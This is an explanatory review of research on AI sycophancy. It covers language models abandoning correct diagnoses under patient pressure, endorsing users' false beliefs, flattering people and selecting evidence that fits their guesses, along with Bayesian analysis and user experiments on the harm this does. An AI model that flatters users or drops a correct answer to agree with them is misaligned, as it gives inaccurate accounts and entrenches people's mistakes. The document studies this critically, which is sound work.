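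The models switched to the patient's false belief in 23.2% of conversations overall and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative. Eight of the nine switched less often as the belief became less plausible, although one of these, Gemma-3-27B, still accepted the invented disease half of the time. The two commercial models did better, with Claude Sonnet 5 accepting 10.7% of close alternatives and no invented diseases, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepting 15.7% and 2.8%. Resistance to implausible beliefs is less reassuring for doctors than for patients with far-fetched theories, since a doctor's wrong diagnosis is presumably more often a close alternative, such as pneumonia when the patient has a clot in the lung.

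How patients presented themselves also mattered. Patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had long dismissed them had their belief accepted in 43.0% of conversations. For the other three types of patient who named a diagnosis, the averages ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%.

Counting only the conversations in which the model accepted the patient's belief also understates the damage. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model switched to a third diagnosis that differed from both its first answer and the patient's belief. On exam-style cases, pressure towards a close alternative diagnosis lowered accuracy by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points.

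Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them resist. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, kept correct diagnoses under pressure much better than DeepSeek-V3.2. But a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had the highest reversal rate in Ping's study, so reasoning does not reliably stop a model from abandoning a correct answer.

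### Rates in recent models

Xiao's team tested nine models, including the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave up 96% of its correct diagnoses when a simulated chief of medicine pressed it for three turns, but only 16% when the user just kept asking it to check. It had been among the most accurate of the nine before the pressure began, so knowing the right answer and keeping to it appear to be separate abilities.

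*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing 19 models available in October 2025. Simulated patients demanded a scan, antibiotics or opioids that medical guidelines advised against. The models' rates of agreement ranged from 0% to 100%, and neither size nor recency consistently predicted how often a model agreed. The patient's tactic made little difference, as average rates stayed between 35.1% and 39.3%. However, these figures measure how often models gave in to a request, which a model can do without endorsing a false belief.

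*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five chatbots on 200 diagnostic scenarios in March 2026. With a neutral prompt, the chatbots got 53.5% to 65.0% right. When the prompt added that a radiologist had given a specific wrong diagnosis, they got between 28.5% and 44.0% right. Unusually, the researchers separated the cases each chatbot had answered correctly under the neutral prompt from those it had got wrong. In eight of ten comparisons, chatbots adopted the suggested diagnosis more often in the cases they had got wrong. In those cases the chatbot would have given a wrong diagnosis even without the suggestion, so its agreement did not replace a correct answer.

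| Study | Models | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 14, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus | Inappropriate agreement with a claim in a single message | 0.18% to 47.88% |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | Switch to a close but wrong diagnosis after three turns | 10.7% and 15.7% |
| Geduk and colleagues | Five chatbots, March 2026 | Acceptance of a suggested wrong diagnosis | 12.5% to 54.0% |
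| Ping and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Adoption of a false medical claim | 0.15% to 4.50% |
| Ping and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Reversal of a correct medical answer | 0.41% to 14.12% |

These rates cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and definitions differ. Rates also vary within rows. On one test, some recent models almost never endorse a false claim, while others do so nearly half of the time, so no single figure describes how sycophantic AI is.

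### Pleasing the user or following the context

In Geduk's experiment, the prompt attributed the wrong diagnosis to a radiologist or to nobody, never to the user. The chatbots still accepted it, which is hard to explain as flattery. The simplest alternative explanation is that a language model tends to repeat whatever is prominent in the text it receives, so if a doctor mentions pneumonia, the model is more likely to answer "pneumonia".

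Models have to revise their answers in light of new information, such as a test result the user has just supplied. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes that sycophancy occurs when models, in making these revisions, give the user's unsupported opinion more weight than it deserves.

In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were given multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly, along with a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. Only the source of the claim varied. Credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed the models far more often than the user did. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually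 sided with the source.

In some trials, the researchers also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. If the models were agreeing to please the user, this should have reduced the agreement, but it made almost no difference. Preference training could still be the cause, because it could instil a habit of agreeing that persists whoever reads the answer.

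A further comparison included questions that the models had initially got wrong, where the user or a credible source suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these rates include accepted corrections as well as endorsed errors. When the suggestions came from credible sources, Opus 5 accepted 27% and Sonnet 5 accepted 98%. In open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of internal weights that supported sycophancy, and the models then also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. Sycophancy and openness to correction therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms.

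Simple repetition does not explain why the same words carry more weight when they come from a better source. When Manoranjan's simulated patients expressed doubt without naming a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Repetition cannot explain this either, because the patients offered no rival answer to repeat. The updating account can, because an objection is at least weak evidence of a mistake.

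Other findings are harder to explain without some tendency to accommodate the user:

- Shapira's models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.
- In Bhattacharjee's tests, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.
- Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average and increased it in all 14 models. A profile of somebody else had little effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that agreement tends to rise when a model has earlier conversations or a stored profile of the user.
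- *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented the same items in a casual frame, a neutral one and one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. It attributes the sycophancy it observed to the casual frame.

A user's openness to disagreement or casual tone is little evidence of whether a claim is true, so a model that only weighed evidence should mostly ignore both. These comparisons are imperfect, however, because a user who seems closed to disagreement may also sound more certain, and a model could treat that certainty as evidence.

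The two explanations are also compatible, since preference training could cause the model to give the user's opinion too much weight. A more direct test would present the same model, before and after preference training, with identical claims from the user and from an equally credible third party. If the model deferred more to the user alone after training, that would suggest it was trying to please the user. If deference to both increased equally, that would suggest training had made the model more responsive to claims in general. If neither increased, that would mean the cause was in an earlier stage of training.

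## How much is an AI's agreement worth as evidence?

The doctor who suspected pneumonia had a reason to feel surer after the AI agreed only if it would have agreed less readily with a doctor who was wrong. An AI that endorses every diagnosis gives no doctor a reason for more confidence, however accurate it would be on its own. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts a number on this:

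odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | user right) / P(agree | user wrong)

The odds that a user is right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. When the AI agrees with the user, multiply those odds by a ratio, which is how often the AI agrees with users who are right divided by how often it agrees with users who are wrong. If it agrees equally often with both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

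### Independent and sycophantic agreement

Suppose a user answers yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has a clot, correctly 60% of the time, and an AI answering on its own is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is just as accurate on the questions the user gets wrong. When the user is right, the AI agrees 80% of the time. When the user is wrong, the AI agrees only if it is wrong too, which happens 20% of the time. Agreement is therefore 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely when the user is right, so it raises the odds that the user is right from 1.5 to 6, and the probability from 60% to 85.7%.

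Now suppose that the AI sees the user's opinion first, and in three out of four cases where its own answer would have differed, it drops that answer and agrees. The two rates become:

P(agree | user right) = 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.95

P(agree | user wrong) = 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.80

The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.19, and agreement raises 60% only to 64%. The difference is easier to see in counts.

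| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent AI | AI that drops three in four differing answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees, user right | 480 | 570 |
| AI agrees, user wrong | 80 | 320 |
| AI disagrees, user right | 120 | 30 |
| AI disagrees, user wrong | 320 | 80 |
| User's chance of being right after agreement | 85.7% | 64.0% |
| User's chance of being right after disagreement | 27.3% | 27.3% |

The sycophantic AI endorses 320 mistakes. It would have made 80 of these mistakes on its own, so those are coincidental confirmations. The other 240 are sycophantic confirmations, where the AI would have warned the user if it had answered independently.

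An objection from the sycophantic AI is as strong evidence as one from the independent AI. Either lowers the chance that the user is right from 60% to 27.3%, because the sycophantic AI suppresses correct and incorrect objections at the same rate. But the sycophantic AI objects in only 11% of cases, compared with 44% for the independent one. A user who switched answers whenever the AI objected would be right 80% of the time with the independent AI and 65% of the time with the sycophantic one, barely better than the 60% with no AI.

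A user who treats the sycophantic AI's agreement as independent will feel 85.7% sure but be right 64% of the time, which makes them overconfident by about 22 percentage points. This happens in the 89% of cases where the AI agrees with them.

The damage depends on how often the AI gives way and which answers it drops. If it dropped one differing answer in ten, its agreement would still raise a 60% probability to about 81%. If it dropped half of them, the rise would be to 69%. An AI that gave way mostly when its own answer was wrong would do less harm, because its agreement would be more informative than if it gave way indiscriminately, and its remaining objections would be more reliable than if it never gave way.

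A more accurate AI does not solve the problem. If an AI's own answers were always right and it answered independently, its agreement would prove the user right. But if it still dropped its answer in three of every four cases where the user's differed, it would agree with every user who was right and with 75% of those who were wrong. Its agreement would then be at most 1.33 times (1 / 0.75) as likely when the user was right as when the user was wrong, and would raise a 60% chance that the user was right to no more than 67%.

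Sycophancy reduces the value of an AI's agreement even more on questions with many possible answers, because two independent advisers rarely make the same mistake by chance. With five options and equally tempting wrong answers, independent agreement would raise the probability that an answer is right from 60% to 96%, while the sycophantic AI's agreement would raise it to 65%. Wrong answers are seldom equally tempting, though. If a doctor and an AI both miss a clot, they are more likely to choose pneumonia than an obscure diagnosis.

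An AI's agreement can also become weaker evidence even when the AI behaves rationally. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, treats a user's opinion as evidence and counts as sycophancy only the extra shift in a model's answer that occurs because the opinion came from the user. The AI in the example is clearly sycophantic by that standard. Its own answers have 4 to 1 odds of being right and the user's have 1.5 to 1, so it should not adopt the user's answer unless it is unusually unsure of its own.

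If a specialist is right 90% of the time and an AI is less accurate, the AI would be right more often if it deferred to the specialist. But it would then agree every time, including when the specialist was wrong. Its agreement would therefore be no evidence that the specialist was right, even if its answer was the best available.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Hiding the user's opinion from the AI restores the full ratio of 4 only if the user's errors and the AI's are independent. Their errors are often correlated, which makes coincidental confirmation more common.

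Suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The user gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Overall, the user is still right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, but agreement now raises the user's chance of being right to 79% instead of 86%. On the hard questions alone, it raises the chance from 30% to 39%, so the user is still probably wrong when the AI agrees. If the AI gets a kind of yes/no question wrong more than half of the time, as it might with the hazy patch on the X-ray, its agreement is evidence against the user's answer.

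Measurements show that people and AI systems share errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions, ranging from factual claims to whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. It was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of the questions, only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, and both were wrong on 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13%.

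If all of these had been yes/no questions, Sonnet's agreement would have raised the chance that the human answer was right from 62.5% to 69%. An equally accurate adviser whose errors were independent of the human's would have raised it to 76%. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so when Sonnet and the human were both wrong, they probably sometimes gave different answers, and actual agreement would have raised the chance to somewhat more than 69%. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks that both people and models found difficult.

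Checking an AI's answer with a second AI does not help much. Shi and colleagues measured how similar errors were on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and found 0.41 between people and models but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People who had AI help also shared more of the AI's errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, while people who had seen candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison was not designed to establish cause, but it suggests that a doctor who formed a view with one chatbot's help should not be much reassured when another chatbot agrees.

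The overlap between human and AI errors varies widely between tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a dataset in which people and AI made almost none of the same errors. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tested 500 questions about collections of documents, people and Gemini 3 Pro each got about 82% right, but on 107 questions one was right and the other wrong. The paper concludes that people and AI agents solve fundamentally different questions. This overstates the difference, since there would have been about 148 such questions if their errors were independent.

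Stronger models may share fewer of people's mistakes. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Most did better on the puzzles that people found easy, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. A model that finds fewer of the same problems hard might still give the same wrong answers as people when it fails. On everyday reasoning problems, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that a small open model's responses often resembled a person's as closely as another person's did.

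The overlap between human and AI errors is difficult to remove with instructions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction when they make forecasts. The researchers prompted models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human's reasoning, or to rely on different information. The models' errors remained positively correlated with people's in all but one case.

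If a doctor and an AI both base their diagnosis on the same X-ray, the AI's agreement is partly a second reading of evidence the doctor has already used. A doctor who treats that agreement as independent counts the same evidence twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this "correlation neglect". Earlier experiments had found it in people combining several sources.

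In their model, the effect of AI advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, people benefit from the advice even if they ignore the overlap. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse, because double-counting the shared information does more harm than the new information does good. With high overlap, it is better for either the person or the AI to decide alone than for the person to decide with the AI's advice. People who correctly allow for the overlap can't be harmed in this way, since they can always give the advice no weight.

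### An adviser that chooses the evidence

When chatbots agree with a user, they usually offer examples and reasons too. These should help the user find a mistake, unless they were chosen to fit what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, models a sycophantic adviser that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. The user mistakes these for a fair sample of the real world, but otherwise reasons correctly.

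Suppose two thirds of the findings in a pneumonia patient favour pneumonia and one third favour a clot, with the proportions reversed in a clot patient. Each finding then doubles or halves the odds of pneumonia. A doctor who is 60% sure of pneumonia tells the adviser so, and the adviser supplies nine findings as if pneumonia were certain. Typically six favour pneumonia and three favour a clot, so the odds rise eightfold, from 1.5 to 12, and the doctor becomes 92% sure, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. If the patient had a clot, nine findings from an unbiased adviser would typically have lowered the doctor's belief to 16%.

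The sycophantic adviser does not change the average belief across many users. The model assumes that users state hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think they are, so if 60% of such doctors named pneumonia and 40% a clot, the advice would push each group towards its own answer. Individual doctors would become much surer, but the average belief in pneumonia would stay at 60%, no nearer the truth.

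Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They recruited 557 people online to work out a hidden rule for three-number sequences, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers rising by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated the rule they had in mind and rated how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences. Every sequence chosen in the confirming, disconfirming and random groups obeyed the true rule.

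| Group | How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gave even-number sequences chosen without regard to the participant's guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 for "rising by two" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
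| Default | Ran the game with no instruction about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

The clearest result is that people who received random sequences, unrelated to their guess, found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The difference between confirming and disconfirming sequences was not statistically significant. Disconfirming sequences may have helped less than random ones because a sequence that rules out one guess can suggest another. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "rising by two" but suggests "rising in equal steps."

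Confidence moved in the opposite direction to discovery. On the 100-point scale, it rose by an average of 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 in the default group, but fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming group and 56.8 in the random group. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they had at least become much less sure of their answers.

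People in the random group were also the most likely to drop out, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If most of those who left hadn't found the rule, the 29.5% discovery rate is too high. But even if none of them had found it, the rate would be about a quarter, far higher than with the default chatbot.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about the effect of choosing examples that fit a guess than about why the default chatbot chose them. The chatbot may have learned to please users, or it may have treated a stated guess as a request to illustrate it. The agreeable group found the rule about twice as often as the default group, which suggests that praise was not the main obstacle. People might also hold on to a medical or political belief more or less firmly than to a guess in an abstract number puzzle that took about five minutes and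 had nothing at stake.

### Users who know about sycophancy

A rational user in this model is misled by one false assumption, that the adviser's examples do not depend on what the user has said. The yes/no example relies on the same assumption. If the user knew that the AI drops its own answer three times in four when it differs from theirs, they would take its agreement to mean a 64% chance that they were right, not 85.7%. They would learn little from the agreement but would not be overconfident.

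Users usually don't know the rate and would have to infer it. Rare disagreement is a clue, since an independent AI that is right 80% of the time must disagree with any user in at least 20% of cases, while the sycophantic one disagrees in only 11%. But a user who is also unsure of the AI's accuracy could draw the more flattering conclusion that both of them are usually right. A user who is right 93% of the time and an independent AI that is right 95% of the time would also disagree in about 11% of cases.

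Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who try to work out both the truth and how sycophantic the chatbot is. Each user began undecided between a true and a false claim and exchanged up to 100 messages with the chatbot. In each reply, the chatbot either reported a random fact or, with a set probability, said whatever would best support the opinion the user had just expressed. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

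Among users who assumed the chatbot was impartial, half became sure of a false claim when it always flattered them and could invent facts. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

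Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to become certain of something false. Bayes' rule limits this risk, since someone who starts undecided, with assumptions about the chatbot that are accurate on average, can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. But at some levels of sycophancy, these users still became falsely certain more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could invent facts, this happened when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above that, users noticed that the chatbot kept agreeing with them and discounted what it told them.

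A chatbot limited to true facts misled these informed users more than one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective use of true facts leaves fewer signs of sycophancy for users to detect.

These simulated users got all their information from the chatbot, which had only a few facts about a single claim. A real chatbot may tell people things they had not considered, even while it flatters them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a measurably sycophantic AI moved people away from their initial leanings on average across 30 decision tasks.

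## What happens to people whose mistake an AI endorses?

When an AI endorses people's mistakes, they almost always stick with them and tend to become more confident in them. Many would have kept their answer anyway, since people rarely abandon one unprompted. The harm therefore depends on what would have happened without the endorsement. Compared with getting no advice, people lose only the doubts they might have had on their own. But if the AI would otherwise have advised them without seeing their view, they lose a warning whenever that advice would have been right. Researchers have made both comparisons, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

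### Advisers that happened to make the same mistake

In the tumour cell experiment, 28 pathology staff made estimates first without an AI and then with one. The experiment offers evidence on coincidental confirmation as well as automation bias. The AI worked only from the images, so any error it shared with a participant was coincidental. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* whether participants gave a wrong AI estimate more weight when it was close to their own wrong estimate.

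The analysis started with 216 assessments in which the unaided estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final one was off by more than 5 percentage points. For every extra point between the person's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. A person who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, regardless of the distance, would produce the same pattern, so this pattern alone is not evidence of confirmation bias.

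To rule out that explanation, Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave each estimate, separately for when the two were close and when they were far apart.

| Distance between the two estimates | Cases | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

They concluded that participants relied more on the AI when it repeated their mistake, and that this was confirmation bias. The figures don't support such a firm conclusion. The AI's weight differs by 0.17 between the rows, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.18, so chance could easily have produced it. The weights are also hard to separate when the two estimates are close. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 44% and she settles on 43%, she may have followed the AI or just read the image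 slightly differently the second time.

The researchers also chose the two sets of cases by different rules. A close case counted only if all three estimates erred on the same side, so the analysis excluded cases where the AI repeated a pathologist's mistake and she then corrected it. A distant case counted only if the pathologist's first and final estimates were both wrong, but the AI could be right or wrong. These rules can produce different weights even if people treat near and distant advice alike. The link between distance and final estimate is also not limited to confirmed mistakes. It appeared when participants ended up within 5 points of the truth, with a slope of 0.52, compared with 0.64 for moderate errors and 0.49 for large ones.

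Time pressure weakened the link, with the slope falling from 0.65 to 0.56 under the ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues had expected hurried pathologists to show more confirmation bias, but they interpreted the lower slope as evidence of less bias. A simpler explanation is that the slope falls whenever people move further towards the AI. Moving 35% of the way gives a slope of 0.65, and moving 44% gives 0.56. If so, the lower slope is another measure of participants' greater reliance on the AI under the countdown.

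Participants were also more confident in their final estimates when the AI's estimate was close to their own (3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.24 when it was not). But the AI's agreement may not explain the difference, because an easy-to-read image would both make a pathologist more confident and bring her estimate closer to the AI's. Comparing the changes in each person's confidence would be better evidence of the AI's effect.

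Shared errors were common in the experiment. In 78 of the 560 assisted assessments, the person and the AI made similar errors in the same direction, and the person's final estimate was still wrong. It is unclear whether the AI's agreement kept those people from correcting themselves.

An earlier study by Rosenbacke found an even larger share of confirmed mistakes. Physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. According to a summary by Rosbach and colleagues, almost none of the physicians revised an incorrect judgment after the AI had confirmed it, and these confirmed mistakes made up two thirds of all errors. Counting only the correct judgments that physicians gave up would have missed most of the errors. But the low rate of revision is weak evidence of the AI's influence, because a physician who gets no advice also has little reason to revise.

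The same problem affects research on whether people accept advice. *What's the Difference?*, the study of people who diagnose themselves with AI help, cites an experiment by Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan in which mental health professionals made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a mock AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis. Accepting a matching recommendation requires no change of mind, so the higher acceptance rate is almost inevitable. The higher trust is more informative, but it could also be reasonable, because a professional who is usually right should expect advice to be right more often when it matches her own view.

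### Confidence after agreement

*What's the Difference?* comes closer to isolating the effect of agreement, because the researchers decided in advance when the AI would agree. Each of 81 laypeople read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis and explained in two or three sentences how it fit the symptoms. The recommendation matched the participant's choice in half of the cases and differed from it in the other half. Participants did not know that the AI was as likely to agree with a bad choice as with a good one, and that its agreement was therefore no evidence that they were right.

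| | After agreement | After contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The researchers attribute the uneven change in confidence to confirmation bias, but it can also occur without bias when people can switch answers. They assume that someone who treated both kinds of evidence equally would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement. Take the yes/no example from the previous section, in which a user is right 60% of the time and an independent AI 80%. After agreement, the user should be 86% sure. After contradiction, the user should switch and be 73% sure of the new answer. Confidence in the current answer rises both times, but more after agreement.

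Participants who switched their diagnosis became slightly more confident, by 0.24 points. Those who kept theirs after the AI contradicted it lost only 0.36 points of confidence, which fits confirmation bias better. But they probably also trusted the AI least, so they had little reason to doubt themselves when it disagreed.

For someone who starts out wrong, the reaction to agreement is what matters. Worthless agreement made people nearly one point more confident, and they confirmed their choice in less than half the time they took after a contradiction. If their diagnosis was mistaken, this would entrench it. The experiment cannot show how often that happened, because the researchers had no medical training and did not score the diagnoses for correctness. It also had no condition in which participants answered twice without receiving advice, so some of the added confidence may have come from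 thinking about the case again or from hearing the reasons given. The effects were the same with a human-like voice and a machine-like one.

### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

Few experiments have given people a sycophantic assistant and then checked their work against a known solution. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had to repair two programs that train models, one to predict people's incomes and the other to predict wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each. In the income program, for example, one of the two groups the model had to tell apart was ten times as large as the other.

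Each student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Before chatting, they wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to start from those ideas. Another language model, which had the solutions, picked out the misconceptions in each message and passed them to the chatbot. Both chatbots therefore received the same information and differed only in that the researchers had instructed one to validate the student's beliefs.

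The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program. Bo and colleagues measured how far the students closed the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. On average, students closed 49% of the gap with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement.

A quiz about the program's faults, taken before and after the chat, suggests how the difference arose. Students rated 12 statements from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their wrong beliefs moved significantly towards the truth only with the less sycophantic chatbot. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The number of correct beliefs at the end did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the difference lay mainly in how strongly students held their beliefs.

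Students relied on the two chatbots, and included misconceptions in their messages to them, about equally often, but the advice they got differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program did not have and received code to fix it. The code failed to run, and the student spent several rounds trying to repair it. The student later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

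Bo and colleagues classified 47% of students' work with the sycophantic chatbot as over-reliance, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. The difference is partly due to their definition, which counted over-reliance when a student asked a misconceived question, the chatbot confirmed the misconception and the student acted on it. A chatbot that rarely confirms misconceptions can rarely produce over-reliance by this definition, even if students follow it uncritically. The gap in program scores does not depend on the definition.

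Of these studies, the experiment comes closest to measuring missed corrections, because it compares agreeing advice with corrective advice on problems with known solutions. But the less sycophantic chatbot was unusually well informed about the students' misconceptions, so an ordinary assistant would probably have corrected fewer of them. The experiment also had no group working without AI. Students who made no progress with the sycophantic chatbot might have made none alone, or might have found some of the errors if it had not directed them to the wrong ones.

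Correction did not always work either. One student believed that a program was not overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns). The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student ignored the advice, so an endorsement would have changed little in this case. The student later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had disagreed.

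### Sycophancy in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with 2,405 participants in *Science* in 2026, in which a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. The result does not show how many mistakes the AI endorsed, because personal conflicts have no agreed right answer against which to check the advice, and some people who were unwilling to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that the sycophantic AI was compared with one that the researchers had steered in the opposite direction. The difference may therefore reflect some benefit from the challenging AI as well as harm from the agreeable one, and it does not show how people would have felt had they consulted no AI.

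### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without AI, and their results are the strongest evidence that sycophantic advice can still improve decisions. In March 2026, about 1,500 people in the United States each faced ten of 30 decisions, which included estimating a tax bill, dividing $1,000 between savings and shares, and choosing how much money to send to a stranger. After reading about each decision, participants said which of two ways they were leaning, such as towards sending little or a substantial amount. They then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot, usually for about three minutes.

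The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the suggested opening message included which way the person was leaning. The researchers instructed the chatbot either just to have a friendly, concise conversation (the baseline prompt) or also to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons (the more sycophantic prompt).

Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration when it supported the person's leaning, and it tended to agree with people and flatter them. If people had taken this advice at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that this would happen.

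Talking to the baseline chatbot instead brought the two groups closer together. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and the conversation reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with each group moving about 0.1 standard deviations towards the other. The gap appeared to shrink in 25 of the 30 tasks, significantly so in ten, and only one task showed an increase that came close to significance. In the seven tasks with objectively correct answers, the movement was an improvement overall, as errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

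| Effect compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Size of errors on objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Confidence that the leaning was in the right direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, objective tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

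Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by noting that the chatbot was informative as well as sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning and 38% did not. A person who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons to go the other way, so hearing even a few of them can matter. One participant was leaning towards committing to many paid counting jobs. The chatbot mentioned the extra money but also warned several times that the work would feel longer than expected, and the participant settled on ten.

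Agreement still did some damage. Of the considerations the more sycophantic chatbot raised, 77% supported the person's leaning, a higher share than with the other chatbot, and it hardly moved people away from their leanings. Conversations with the two chatbots lasted equally long, so extra time to think cannot explain the difference. The more sycophantic chatbot's benefit for accuracy was also less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the reduction in errors fell to 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant.

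The more sycophantic chatbot also came close to entrenching people's views. It made people surer that they were leaning in the right direction, but their choices were about as far apart as they would have been without AI, so a study that recorded only choices would have found no effect.

### Why the results differ

A chatbot can help people on average and still fail most of those who start out wrong. In the previous section's yes/no example, the sycophantic AI raised the accuracy of users who followed its objections from 60% to 65%, but it objected to only a fifth of their mistakes. An experimenter would correctly find a benefit when comparing it with no AI, and serious harm when comparing it with the independent AI, which raised accuracy to 80%.

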